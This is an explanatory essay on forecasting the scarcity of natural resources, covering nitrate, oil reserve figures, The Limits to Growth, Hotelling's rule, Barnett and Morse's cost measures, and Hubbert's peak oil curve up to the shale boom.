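Nordhaus chose the breeder reactor as his backstop. Breeders make more nuclear fuel than they use, and pilot plants were already running. He left out solar power because solar generating equipment cost perhaps a hundred times as much as conventional plant. Breeders never became a significant source of power, while solar panels are now among the cheapest. Verbruggen, in *Backstop technology*, calls the concept inspiring but the choice of nuclear power unfounded. Crookes had also backed the wrong process. He expected electric arcs to fix the nitrogen needed to feed the world, but the Haber–Bosch process prevailed,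 partly because it needed far less electricity.

### Forecasting with a substitute nobody has built

Crookes knew in 1898 that fixing nitrogen was physically possible, but it was not yet a proven substitute for natural nitrate. Nobody had done it on a large scale, and he had extrapolated his cost estimate of £5 a ton from a laboratory experiment. Fifteen years later, Chilean nitrate was still the cheaper source for nitric acid.

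Crookes could have made his forecast more useful by saying that wheat would run short unless someone could make 12 million tons of nitrate a year by 1931, at a price farmers could pay. People could then have checked cost, scale and lead time as work proceeded. Simple multiplication would have exposed his mistake about Niagara early. Lead time was more encouraging. The process went from Haber's bench to the Oppau plant in four years, fifteen years after Crookes's address, while even the pessimists expected the Chilean deposits to last twenty years at the then-current rate of export. The same checks apply to any proposed substitute for a scarce resource, including synthetic data, the text that AI models write to train other models.

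They don't help where there is nothing to build. Armstrong thought the future limit on food would be phosphate, which has no substitute in crops.

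## Reserve figures that kept growing, 1914 to the present

When Crookes wrote, local experts expected Chile's nitrate to last another 20 to 30 years. The world's estimated oil reserves have often been enough for a similar period. Those estimates have not shrunk, although the world now uses about as much oil in three weeks as it did in all of 1938.

### Warnings about American oil

In 1909 a US Geological Survey report estimated the country's total oil at 10 to 24.5 billion barrels and predicted that it would run out by about 1935, though the estimate may have covered only fields already in production. A gloomier estimate was that 5.8 billion barrels remained at the end of 1914. *Are We Running Out of Oil?* (Porter, 1995), a paper for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, attributes that figure to Ralph Arnold, though lists of failed predictions often credit it to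 the Bureau of Mines. A bureau geologist did warn the Senate in 1916 that output would peak within five years and that the country faced "a national crisis of the first magnitude".

The best known of these estimates is by David White, the Survey's chief geologist. *The Unmined Supply of Petroleum in the United States* (White, 1919) reported that Americans had pumped 4.6 billion barrels and had about 6.74 billion left. White thought nobody could find and pump the rest as fast as the country was consuming oil, so he expected output to peak within five years, possibly two, and then to decline for as long as 75. One newspaper divided the remainder by yearly consumption and ran the story as *Oil for Sixteen Years*. As with Jevons, readers mistook the forecast of a peak for a date of exhaustion.

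White was wrong about the peak too. American output kept growing, with interruptions, until 1970. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, puts total US production by 2021 at 239 billion barrels, about 35 times what White thought was left. White had allowed for an error of 25%, according to Kovarik's *The oil reserve fallacy*. The early estimates mostly covered known fields and land that closely resembled them, and geologists did not yet have seismic surveys to look for oil elsewhere.

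In 1925 the American Petroleum Institute limited "proven reserves" to oil that engineers were sure of beyond reasonable doubt. It left out undiscovered fields because any figure for them would be a guess. The institute said in its reports that the number had no bearing on how much oil remained, but people went on dividing it by yearly output. By Porter's figures, the United States had about 11 years of proven reserves in 1947 and about 9 years in 1993, despite pumping nearly 130 billion barrels in between.

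### Why companies prove only part of what they have

Companies put off proving oil reserves because drilling costs money now, while a dollar earned 30 years from now is worth only about 6 cents today at a 10% interest rate. Companies may also keep quiet about what they know. In *Mineral Resources*, a Geological Survey summary, Pratt and Brobst (1974) wrote that mining companies might not be candid because they did not want to inform competitors and because some states taxed ore in the ground.

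Vincent McKelvey, the Survey's director, proposed a classification in 1972 that shows what reserve figures leave out. It sorts a mineral by how certain geologists are that it exists and by whether anyone could extract it at a profit. Porter applied a version of it to Survey estimates of the world's conventional oil at the start of 1993, in billions of barrels:

| | Found | Not yet found |
|---|---|---|
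| Profitable to extract | 1,103 | 582 |
| Not profitable to extract | 3,498 | 1,130 |

R/P uses only the oil in the top left box, or the proven part of it. Discovery moves oil from right to left, while higher prices and better techniques move it from the bottom row to the top. Lower prices move it back down. Nearly three quarters of the oil still in the ground was in the bottom row. Much of it will stay there, because companies usually abandon a field after recovering about a third of its oil.

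Pratt and Brobst use American copper to show how price affects reserves. At 50 cents a pound, the country had reserves of 83 million tons. At 75 cents it would have had 114 million, and at $2, 180 million. Quadrupling the price would therefore have roughly doubled the reserves, with no new discoveries. Pratt and Brobst warn against taking too much comfort from this, since turning poor or undiscovered ore into reserves would need "enormous research efforts, with long lead times".

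### World oil since 1938

The British energy minister gave Parliament a table of BP's figures up to 1979, which Hansard (1980) printed. The 1992 row below comes from Porter, and the 2011 row from BP text reproduced by Wermac. The 2025 row uses a preliminary count of reserves and a forecast of output, both from the Oil & Gas Journal's *OGJ survey reveals increase in global oil & gas reserves* (2025).

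| End of year | Reserves (billion barrels) | Yearly output (billion barrels) | R/P (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 34 | 2.0 | 17 |
| 1950 | 90 | 4.0 | 22 |
| 1960 | 298 | 8.0 | 37 |
| 1970 | 621 | 17.5 | 35 |
| 1979 | 649 | 24.0 | 27 |
| 1992 | 999 | 22 | 45 |
| 2011 | 1,653 | 30.5 | 54 |
| 2025 | 1,773 | 36.0 | 49 |

The ratio of reserves to annual output fell by ten years between 1960 and 1979, as output tripled and reserves only doubled. At the 1979 rate of output, the reserves known then would have run out in 2006. The world used about 649 billion barrels by that year, but companies and governments added far more than that to the reserves.

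The figure also depends on who counts the reserves. DieselNet's *Rystad* (2025) reports that Rystad Energy, a consultancy, put proven reserves at 14 years of output, while the Oil & Gas Journal's figures imply 49. The journal relies on government reports, whose standards vary widely. DieselNet concludes that a massive shortfall is coming within a decade. The 14 years alone cannot support that, because the United States kept producing for half a century with proven reserves of less than 14 years' output. Rystad's discovery figures are more worrying. In 2024 the world extracted 30.1 billion barrels and found 1.8 billion.

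### What reserve growth consists of

Discovery mattered most when the Middle East was opening up, and even there the experts were too pessimistic. Porter repeats a story that three of the world's largest oil companies turned down a cheap chance to explore Kuwait because their experience in Iraq and Iran had convinced them the geology was wrong for oil. Gulf Oil, which knew the region less well, accepted the offer and found one of the world's great oil provinces.

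In older oil regions, most additions to reserves come from known fields. In 1966, American companies expected to recover 29.5% of the oil in the fields they had found in the 48 contiguous states. By 1979, they expected to recover 32.1% from the same fields. That small increase supplied over 56% of the reserves added in those years. *Development of Hubbert's Peak Oil Theory and Analysis of its Continued Validity* (Peebles, 2017) cites an estimate that known fields supplied 89% of additions to American reserves between 1978 and 1990. Worldwide, each extra percentage point of recovery would add 60 to 80 billion barrels, about two years of present output.

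Reserves can rise or fall with prices. US crude oil reserves fell by 3.9% in 2023, to 46.4 billion barrels, which the Oil & Gas Journal attributes to lower prices.

The last component is redefinition. In 2002 the journal began counting Canada's oil sands, which people had known about for well over a century, and Canadian reserves went from about 5 billion barrels to 180 billion. Venezuela's reserves later grew in much the same way, through its extra-heavy oil. The two countries now account for 473 billion of the 1,773 billion barrels in the world total. Without them, R/P would be about 36 years. The increase had a real basis, since companies had learned to extract this oil at a profit, and Canada produces a great deal of it.

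Kern River, a Californian field discovered in 1899, shows how these causes combine. By 1942 it had produced 278 million barrels and had an estimated 54 million left, for a lifetime total of 332 million. Over the next 44 years it produced another 736 million barrels and still had 970 million left, as the economist Morris Adelman pointed out in 1995. The expected total had grown sixfold, to nearly 2 billion barrels, without the discovery of a new field. The oil was too thick to flow easily, and in the 1960s operators began injecting steam to thin it. Steam is expensive to make, so the high oil prices of the 1970s made the method worth using much more widely. Any split of the growth between technique and price would be arbitrary, because each depended on the other.

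Optimists often cite Kern River, perhaps for its spectacular numbers, but estimates grew elsewhere too. EPRINC's *History of Oil Production Forecasts Shows Consistent Underestimate* (2025) reports that forecasters raised their estimates for the surrounding San Joaquin Valley and for the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico considerably between 1964 and 1982, and that actual production to 2000 exceeded even the raised estimates. Reserve figures have fallen in other regions, including Norway, where proven reserves dropped from 7.64 billion barrels to 5.92 billion between 2022 and 2024.

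### The OPEC revisions

In the late 1980s Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates together raised their reported reserves by about 300 billion barrels, nearly as much as all the reserves outside the Middle East. No surge of drilling preceded the increases. All five belonged to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, which was then setting production quotas for its members. A country with larger reserves could argue for a larger quota. The geologist Colin Campbell thought only about 100 billion barrels of the increase were real.

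Porter offers an innocent explanation, that the countries may have been correcting figures that were too low. They had some of the richest and least explored oil land in the world. The Geological Survey's estimate gives this some support. The Survey put identified oil in the Middle East at 597 billion barrels, compared with official reserves of 662 billion, which suggests some exaggeration but much less than Campbell alleged. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Survey and Campbell drew heavily on the same commercial database and still disagreed.

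R/P rose over the long run even if the disputed revisions are excluded. Without any of the 300 billion barrels, it would have been about 32 years at the end of 1992 instead of 45, so the doubtful revisions could account for most of the rise since 1979. But 32 years is still ten years more than in 1950, and output had grown more than fivefold in the meantime.

Reported reserves are still hard to interpret. OPEC members report 70% of the world's proven reserves, and the Oil & Gas Journal changes a country's figure only when it receives evidence for a change. An unchanged number may mean that new reserves have exactly replaced the oil produced, or that nobody has sent an update.

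### The table in The Limits to Growth

The copper and chromium figures discussed earlier come from a table of 19 materials in The Limits to Growth (1972). The book calls R/P the "static index" and the lifetime if use keeps growing the "exponential index". The last column below adds roughly how much world output grew between 1970 and the mid-2020s.

| Material | Static index (years) | Exponential index (years) | With five times the reserves (years) | Growth assumed (per year) | Actual growth (per year) |
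|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 31 | 20 | 50 | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Natural gas | 38 | 22 | 49 | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 | 6.4% | 3.7% |

The exponential indices, which assume that consumption keeps growing exponentially, implied that reserves of all six materials would run out by 2001, counting from 1970. Even with five times the reserves, all except tin would have run out by 2025. World output of all six is higher than it was in 1970.

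In every case, use grew more slowly than the table assumed, often at half the rate or less. The reserve figures were also too low. For oil, the team used 455 billion barrels, while BP's figure for the end of 1970 was 621 billion. Since then the world has pumped roughly 1,400 billion barrels and still reports reserves of 1,773 billion. Together these are about seven times the team's figure, so the fivefold allowance, which looked generous in 1972, was too low. Tin reserves are the clearest example of a working inventory. They were a little over 4 million tonnes in 1970 and are about the same today, although miners have extracted around three times that amount since.

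Defenders of the book reply, correctly, that the table was never a prediction. The book said that real availability would depend on factors far more complicated than either index could express. In 1989 the journalist Ronald Bailey wrote in Forbes that the book had predicted the end of gold by 1981 and of oil by 1992, but he got these dates by adding the exponential indices to the year of publication. Anyone who wants to refute the book has to address its computer model, World3.

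World3 simulates population, industry, food, pollution and a single combined stock of non-renewable resources. Its standard run starts with enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. As the stock shrinks, industry has to put more of its capital into extraction, leaving less to replace factories, until output falls in the first half of the twenty-first century. With twice the resources, growth lasts longer, until pollution ends it. The stock is larger than in the table and the model includes rising costs, but this is still a fixed-stock forecast, since no discovery adds to the total.

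Several researchers have compared the model with what happened. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 were close to the standard run. In 2021 Gaya Herrington used newer data and found that two other scenarios fitted best. One had double the resources and ended in collapse, while the other assumed very rapid technical progress and led to a milder decline. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match the historical record and still got a collapse, though some peaks were higher and later than in the original.

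These results are less alarming than they sound. Nearly everything in the scenarios grows until about 2020, so they resemble one another, and data from that period can hardly show which is right. A good fit to the years of growth does not test the part of the model that produces the decline. Herrington said that the data could not yet distinguish between her two best-fitting scenarios. The re-tests refute the common belief that events have already disproved World3, but they give little reason to think that its resource limit is correct.

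### Peak phosphorus

Dana Cordell, Jan-Olof Drangert and Stuart White raised Armstrong's worry about phosphate again in 2009, forecasting that world phosphorus production would peak around 2033. They added the phosphorus mined since 1900, about 880 million tonnes, to the roughly 2,360 million tonnes in known reserves, and fitted a bell-shaped curve of output to the total. Their method assumed that miners would extract nothing beyond those reserves.

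The following year the International Fertilizer Development Center, a non-profit research body, published a new estimate of world phosphate rock reserves, and in January 2011 the US Geological Survey made a similar revision, raising its figure from 16 billion tonnes to 65 billion. R/P rose from about 100 years to about 370. Nearly all the increase was in Morocco (including Western Sahara), where the Survey's estimate rose from 5.7 billion tonnes to 50 billion. Cordell and her colleagues moved their forecast peak to between 2051 and 2092.

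In 2014 J. D. Edixhoven and colleagues disputed this correction, arguing that the fertiliser centre had relabelled largely hypothetical Moroccan resources as reserves without evidence that anyone could mine them profitably. Others replied that the deposits are real and that reserve figures always change with prices and technique. The dispute affects the R/P figure much more than near-term supply, since even the old reserves covered about a century of output at the 2009 rate. The revision also left about three quarters of the world's reported reserves under one government's control, so politics could restrict supply long before the deposits ran out.

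## Prices and costs as measures of scarcity, from Hotelling to Barnett and Morse

Reserve figures are a poor guide to scarcity, because companies stop proving new deposits once they have enough for a few decades. Economists prefer to look at prices and costs. If a material is getting scarcer, people should have to give up more to obtain it. Krautkraemer (2005), in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*, a survey of the debate, relates the three usual measures as follows:

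price = extraction cost + resource rent

Resource rent is what the material is worth while it is still in the ground. If a barrel of oil sells for $50 and the last barrel produced costs $40 to extract, the rent is $10.

### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how this rent should change over time. Suppose the owner of that barrel can earn 5% interest at the bank. Selling now brings in $10 after costs, which will be $10.50 in a year. If owners expect a rent of $11 next year, they will leave their oil in the ground, and the smaller supply will push up today's price. If they expect $10.20, they will hurry to sell, and today's price will fall. The price settles only when owners gain nothing by switching between now and later:

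p(t+1) − c = (1 + r)(p(t) − c)

Here p is the price, c the extraction cost and r the interest rate. If costs stay the same, the price after t years is

p(t) = c + (p(0) − c)(1 + r)^t

Under Hotelling's rule, the price of a resource minus its extraction cost rises at the rate of interest. Nordhaus's formula for the price of oil before a switch to nuclear power is the same rule with an extraction cost of zero.

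Only the rent grows at 5% a year. Because it starts at a fifth of the price, the price rises by just 1% in the first year. The table shows later years and how two common events change the path.

| Year | Cost stays at $40 | Cost falls by 2% a year | Discovery halves the rent in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 10 | $56 | $49 | $48 |
| 20 | $67 | $53 | $53 |
| 30 | $83 | $65 | $62 |

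When costs fall, the price drops for about seven years, until the rent rises faster than costs fall. For simplicity, the rent still starts at $10, although owners who foresaw the falling costs would value their oil differently from the beginning. A big discovery lowers the price at once, and the rent then grows again from a lower level. A run of discoveries could keep the price down for a very long time.

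If a backstop technology can replace oil at $80, the price in the first column stops rising after about 28 years. If the backstop cost $60 and the oil still lasted 28 years, the rent at the switch would be $20 instead of $40, so today's rent would be $5 and today's price $45.

Rent can also fall because the remaining deposits are poor. *On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule* (2009) explains that when extraction gets more expensive as a deposit empties, that cost, rather than the total amount of material, limits how much is extracted. Companies stop when the next unit would cost more than buyers will pay, and at that point the rent is zero. A low rent can therefore mean either that a resource is abundant or that what remains is hardly worth extracting.

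### Barnett and Morse

Gaudet (2007) writes that few papers have influenced a field of economics as much as Hotelling's. But *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), which Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse wrote for the American research institute Resources for the Future, started from an older idea. Classical economists had expected people to use the best land and the richest ore first, so that each further tonne would take more work. Barnett and Morse therefore measured how much labour and capital American producers used per unit of output between 1870 and 1957. The period was a demanding test because the population quadrupled and mineral use grew fortyfold.

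They tested two versions of the scarcity hypothesis. In the strong version, the cost of extracting resources rises outright. In the weaker one, it rises only relative to costs in the rest of the economy. The weaker version allows for general technical progress, which might otherwise hide growing scarcity. The figures below, which Krautkraemer reproduces, set 1929 at 100.

| Sector | Unit cost, 1870–1900 | Unit cost, 1957 | Relative to rest of economy, 1870–1900 | Relative to rest of economy, 1957 |
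|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 132 | 66 | 97 | 97 |
| Minerals | 211 | 47 | 155 | 69 |
| Sawlogs (labour only) | 59 | 90 | 36 | 130 |

The cost of farm products halved, but this only kept pace with the rest of the economy. Fishing costs fell too. Mineral costs fell most, by more than three quarters, even though minerals are the one group that cannot grow back. Forestry was the exception under both versions. Labour per sawlog rose by about half while labour per unit of other goods fell by more than half, so logs became about 3.6 times as costly relative to other goods.

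Timber prices show the same trend as timber costs. Barnett (1961), in *The Measurement of Change in Natural Resource Economic Scarcity*, a preliminary study for the book, found that timber prices had quadrupled since 1870 relative to other wholesale prices, although Americans were cutting no more wood than at the turn of the century. In 1910 Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the US Forest Service, had predicted a timber famine whose "blighting effects will be felt in every household". He cited the opinion of the best railway engineers that nothing would ever replace the wooden sleeper. Barnett judged that Pinchot was right to expect higher prices but wrong to expect disaster, much as Jevons was about coal. Krautkraemer found no significant upward trend in the prices of forest products after 1960.

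For minerals, prices and costs moved in opposite directions. Barnett found that mineral prices, relative to other wholesale prices, were about 50% higher after the First World War than before it, while labour productivity improved faster in mining than in the economy as a whole. He suggested that purchased inputs might explain the difference, since a mine that buys more machinery, fuel and materials can employ fewer people without becoming cheaper to run. *Scarcity and Growth* counted capital as well as labour but still left out energy. Krautkraemer reports that the output of American mines per unit of energy rose until the mid-1950s and later fell to half its peak. The fall in mining costs was probably real, but the book's cost index overstates it to the extent that mines replaced workers with fuel.

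### Did prices turn upward?

By the late 1970s, resource prices no longer seemed to be falling. Slade (1982), in *Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices*, combined Hotelling's growing rent with the savings from better technique and the added cost of mining poorer ore. If technical progress slows, the price should fall, level out and then rise, forming a U.

Copper seemed to fit this pattern. The average grade of American ore fell from about 5% copper in 1900 to 0.7% by the time Slade wrote. Even so, the real price (adjusted for general inflation) fell until about 1940. Large earth-moving machines had made strip-mining poor deposits possible, and froth flotation, which separates minerals by making them cling to bubbles, had made poor ore cheap to concentrate. Slade thought these methods had then reached their limits and nothing fundamentally new had replaced them.

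Slade fitted straight lines and U-shaped curves to the real prices of eleven metals and fuels, and to a combined mineral index, for 1870 to 1978. The straight lines sloped up for some materials and down for others. All twelve curves bent upward, eleven of them by a statistically significant amount, and every price had passed its lowest point. Slade concluded that these materials were becoming scarce.

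Between 1980 and 1995, by Krautkraemer's figures, the real price of oil fell by 63%, coal by 56%, lead by 58% and silver by 85%. Copper producers found another new technique, dissolving the metal out of the ore and recovering it with an electric current, which let them skip smelting and use material that earlier miners had thrown away. In a study for the World Bank, Slade (1992) found little evidence of scarcity and noted that many prices and rents were falling.

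The U-shaped curves depended heavily on the last few years of data. A U fitted to a century of prices will bend upward if the century ends in a spike, whatever the cause, and the 1970s had an oil cartel as well as poorer ore. Lee, List and Strazicich, in *Nonrenewable Resource Prices*, tested eleven price series for 1870 to 1990 and found that trends with sudden breaks described the data well, which is easier to reconcile with an embargo than with the gradual exhaustion of good ore.

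Politics was only part of the explanation. Hall and Hall's *Concepts and Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity* (1984) found that the unit costs of coal and electricity had started rising before the 1973 embargo, and that the real price of coal rose by at least 64% between 1966 and 1973. They concluded that energy had become scarcer in the 1970s and suggested that this may have strengthened the cartel's position. Their evidence supports a shortage lasting some years, but not the much stronger claim that the trend had permanently reversed.

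### A longer record of prices

In *From Boom to Bust* (2013, revised 2018), Jacks followed the real prices of 40 commodities from 1900 to 2015 and separated slow trends from cycles lasting 20 to 70 years. Real commodity prices completed one cycle between 1903 and 1932 and another between 1965 and 1996. A third began in 1996 and peaked in 2010. Jacks links these cycles to industrialisation and the growth of cities, first in America, then in Europe and Japan, and then in China. Demand exceeds the capacity of mines and wells, sometimes for decades, until new capacity brings prices back to the trend or below it. Slade's data ended in 1978, partway through the second cycle.

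After removing the cycles, Jacks found that commodities as a group had become 34% more expensive in real terms since 1950. Earlier researchers had found a fall of about 1% a year since the mid-nineteenth century. Much of the disagreement comes from what each index contains. The earlier one covered metals and crops but left out energy, while Jacks included energy and weighted each commodity by the value of its output in 1975. Separate commodities moved in very different directions:

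| Commodity | Change in real price trend, 1950 to 2015 |
|---|---|
| Natural gas | +370% |
| Oil | +152% |
| Coal | +23% |
| Iron ore | −11% |
| Aluminium | −57% |
| Cotton | −73% |
| Wheat | −77% |

Broadly, things that people grow became cheaper, fuels and precious metals became more expensive, and results for other metals and minerals were mixed. The price record therefore does not simply refute the pessimists, but fuel prices are hard to interpret as a sign of natural scarcity. Jacks points out that the Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator, in effect set world oil prices from the 1930s until 1973. The oil exporters' cartel had great influence after that, so a comparison between 1950 and 2015 partly measures a change in who controlled supply.

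Even 115 years of data leave the trend somewhat uncertain. Jacks's estimate of the trend's value in 2010 was about 16% higher when he used prices only up to that year than when he included the next five years. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, an essay on a bet about the prices of five metals, reports that an updated version of the index was lower in 2024 than in 1980. Any upward trend since 1950 is modest.

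### Why Hotelling's rule is hard to find in the data

Kronenberg (2008) writes that the evidence clearly refutes the simplest form of Hotelling's rule, in which extraction is free and the price grows at the rate of interest. Krautkraemer (1998) reviewed the research in *Nonrenewable Resource Scarcity* and found that data often failed to fit the rule. He pointed to factors the simple model leaves out, including exploration, differences in ore quality, technical progress and investment. Most studies that estimated the rent found that it had fallen over time.

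Scarcity rent may also be too small a part of the price for anyone to notice its growth. In *Hotelling Takedown*, Giberson discusses a 2011 paper by Rob Hart and Daniel Spiro, who questioned the common assumption that this rent makes up much of the price of oil and coal. If rent were 2% of a price and grew by 5% a year, it would raise the price by only 0.1% in the first year, and almost any change in costs would hide that. Owners could therefore be making the comparison Hotelling described without producing the rising prices associated with his rule.

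The physics of wells also affects how oil producers respond to prices. Soren Anderson, Ryan Kellogg and Stephen Salant showed in *Hotelling under Pressure* (2018) that production from existing wells in Texas did not respond to oil prices, but drilling of new wells responded strongly. Underground pressure limits how fast a well can flow, and the pressure drops as the oil comes out. An owner therefore chooses between producing now and later mainly when deciding whether to drill. This helps explain why oil supply responds little to price at first and more after companies have had time to drill.

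### Norgaard's objection

All these tests assume that prices and costs would rise if a resource were becoming scarce. Norgaard argued in *Economic Indicators of Resource Scarcity* (1990) that this is true only if the people who own and trade the resource know it is scarce. If every oil company wrongly believed that a huge field lay under some desert, they would sell today's oil cheaply, and an economist would take the low price as a sign of plenty.

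Norgaard argued that if traders are well informed, economists could ask them whether resources are scarce instead of using statistics. If traders are poorly informed, the price may reflect only their ignorance. An economist can't tell which is the case without already knowing how scarce the resource is, and so learns nothing from the price.

The suggestion that economists could just ask traders about scarcity is the weaker part of the argument. A price can be informative even if no single trader knows the world's total supply. One trader knows a deposit, another a refining process, and a third what customers will accept as a substitute, and trading combines this knowledge in a way that a questionnaire could not. Traders also lose money when they are wrong, although that doesn't help when they all make the same mistake.

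Barnett and Morse's measure, unit cost, does not depend on foresight, because it records how much work extraction actually took. But it reveals depletion reliably only if people use the best deposits first. If miners reach the richest ore late, costs can fall while the total remaining shrinks. Barnett himself had doubted that people always use the best deposits first, citing trade barriers, distance from cities and land that governments keep closed.

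A better reply is that shared mistakes are eventually discovered. If owners in 1900 had badly overestimated the supply of a metal, they or their successors would have found out within a few decades, and the price would have jumped and stayed high. For most materials this did not happen. Krautkraemer notes that forecasters of oil supply persistently predicted prices that were too high and output that was too low, though they might have been expected to err in both directions. A century of prices is therefore decent evidence that most metals and crops did not become scarce during that century. It is much weaker evidence about the next century, where Norgaard's objection still largely applies.

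Even if traders were perfectly informed, current prices would reveal little about a severe shortage in the distant future. At 5% interest, an extra $100 of rent expected in 50 years adds less than $9 to today's rent, and the same amount expected in 100 years adds less than $1.

### Damage that nobody pays for

Prices also leave out harm to things that nobody owns. The Aral Sea in Central Asia shrank drastically because farmers upstream took its water for irrigation, and 20 of its 24 fish species disappeared. The prices of the farmers' crops did not include this loss. Krautkraemer therefore separates resource commodities, such as copper and wheat, from what he calls resource amenities, which include clean air, a stable climate and working ecosystems. He concludes that technology has made commodities less scarce while amenities have become scarcer, and he doubts that technology alone can reverse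 the growing scarcity of amenities.

Slade argued in 1992 that unpriced environmental damage can hold a price below the full cost but cannot make it fall over time, unless governments are also relaxing their environmental rules. This is a good reason to doubt that pollution explains why metals became cheaper. Rules in rich countries were mostly getting stricter, and Krautkraemer notes that mineral prices fell even as producers began paying for some of the damage. But the full cost did not necessarily fall too. If each further tonne of pollution does more harm than the last, the full cost of a material can rise while its market price declines.

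Stricter regulation can also make a resource look newly scarce. Barnett blamed regulation for part of the rise in energy prices in the 1970s. Hall and Hall replied that the scarcity was real and older than the price rise, because laws such as the Clean Air Act had only begun to charge producers for something they had been using up all along.

### Choosing a measure

Hall and Hall observed that economists disagreed about the best measure partly because they meant different kinds of scarcity. Unit cost suits questions about past extraction, while prices and rents also depend on what people expect.

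| Question | Measure | Useful span |
|---|---|---|
| Has better technique made up for poorer deposits? | Unit cost, including energy | Several past decades |
| Do buyers have to give up more for the material than they used to? | Real price | Longer than one price cycle, so at least 30 years |
| Do owners expect the material to become scarcer? | Resource rent | The next few decades at most |
| Is supply short of demand at the moment? | Real price | Months to a few years |

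Rent is the best measure of the value of what remains in the ground, but researchers can seldom observe it, because owners rarely sell untouched deposits separately from mines and equipment. Most people therefore use price instead, and they easily mistake an answer to the last question in the table for an answer to the second. A sudden rise in the price of memory chips, for example, shows that buyers want more than factories can currently make, but not whether chips will still be expensive once new factories open. Ten-year price comparisons can also mislead, because they cover only about a third of a typical commodity cycle, so their results depend heavily on the starting year.

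## Hubbert's curve and the forecasts of peak oil, 1956 to 2026

While economists looked for scarcity in prices, some geologists tried to predict output directly. The best known was M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell in Houston. In March 1956 he told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that US oil production, which was still growing fast, would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970, fell until 2008 and then rose to a new record in 2018, so his admirers and his critics both have evidence to cite.

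### Drawing the curve

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, started from the fact that exponential growth cannot last. The United States produced 100 million barrels of oil in 1903. Ten doublings would take that to about 100 billion barrels a year, nearly three times what the whole world produces now. To work out what would happen instead, Hubbert relied on two constraints. Output of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. And on a graph of yearly output against time, the area under the curve equals all the oil ever produced:

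Q∞ = ∫ P(t) dt

Here P is yearly output and Q∞ is the total that people will ever extract.

For the United States, Hubbert put this total at 150 billion barrels. He took a colleague's estimate of 110 billion for the land area, raised it to 130 billion because recovery was improving, and added 20 billion for offshore oil. Each rectangle on his graph paper stood for 25 billion barrels, so the area under the whole curve had to equal six rectangles. Americans had already pumped 52.5 billion barrels, or about two rectangles. Output was still growing, so the peak lay ahead. But a late, high peak would leave too little oil for the long decline he expected as old fields slowly emptied. The curve he sketched to meet these conditions peaked in about 1965.

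Hubbert then supposed that his total was 50 billion barrels too low, which is as much oil as eight fields the size of East Texas, one of the country's largest. This moved the predicted peak only to about 1970. As with the exhaustion-time formula, a much larger stock delayed the date only slightly.

### The logistic equation and the straight line

Hubbert drew the 1956 curves by hand. By 1982, according to Deming, he was using the logistic equation, which the Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst had devised to describe population growth. If Q is all the oil produced so far, yearly output is

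P = kQ(1 − Q/Q∞)

At first Q is tiny compared with the total, so the bracket is close to 1 and output grows exponentially at rate k. As the oil is used up, the bracket shrinks towards zero. Output peaks at kQ∞/4, when half the oil is gone, and the decline mirrors the rise.

Dividing both sides by Q gives a straight line:

P/Q = k − (k/Q∞)Q

A forecaster can therefore plot each year's output, as a share of all output to date, against all output to date. If the points fall on a line, extending it to where the share reaches zero gives the total that will ever be produced. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only production records, not a geological survey. It assumes that future discoveries and techniques will continue the pattern of past ones.

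The equation shows how much the date of the peak depends on the total, Q∞. American output in 1955 was 2.42 billion barrels, or 4.6% of the 52.5 billion produced by then (Q). With these figures, choosing a total determines k, and the time left until the peak is ln((Q∞ − Q)/Q)/k.

| Assumed US total (billion barrels) | Peak year | Output at peak (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1964 | 2.7 |
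| 200 | 1972 | 3.1 |
| 239 | 1977 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 1983 | 4.2 |

The first two dates are close to the ones Hubbert drew by eye. The third row uses the amount of oil Americans had pumped by 2021, and the fourth uses a total the Interior Department considered reasonable in 1956. Both give a peak well after 1970. Hubbert's date was right partly because his total was too small, at least if one counts every kind of crude oil.

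### The American record

US output peaked at 3.5 billion barrels in 1970. Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy, notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* that this was nearly 20% above Hubbert's figure, but that his forecast of the timing was close enough to make him famous. Output then fell to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008, apart from a short respite when Alaskan oil began to flow, even though the price of oil quadrupled after the Arab embargo of 1973. This is good evidence that the decline came from the supply side, because if weak demand had caused it, a fourfold price rise should have reversed it.

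Assessments of the curve's accuracy during those decades vary. Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, thought it looked "spot-on" when Hubbert died in 1989 and still pretty good in about 2010. Smil calculates that by 2000 the country was producing 2.3 times what the curve implied. Alaska probably accounts for some of this difference, since Hubbert's forecast covered only the 48 contiguous states and Taylor compared it with output from those states alone.

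Production had risen to 4.0 billion barrels by 2018, above the 1970 record, and it reached 4.5 billion in 2019. A logistic curve cannot rise again after its peak. On the straight-line plot, a logistic curve's yearly output as a share of cumulative output can only fall, but the actual share rose from at most 1% in 2008 to at least 1.9% in 2019.

### Shale

The new oil came from shale and similar rocks, whose pores are too small and too poorly connected for oil to flow into an ordinary well. To extract it, companies drilled down to the oil-bearing layer, then turned the drill sideways and followed the layer for a mile or more. They then pumped in fluid at a pressure high enough to fracture the rock. Sand in the fluid held the cracks open so that oil could drain into the well. Engineers already knew about fracturing in 1956, but Hubbert did not foresee its widespread use.

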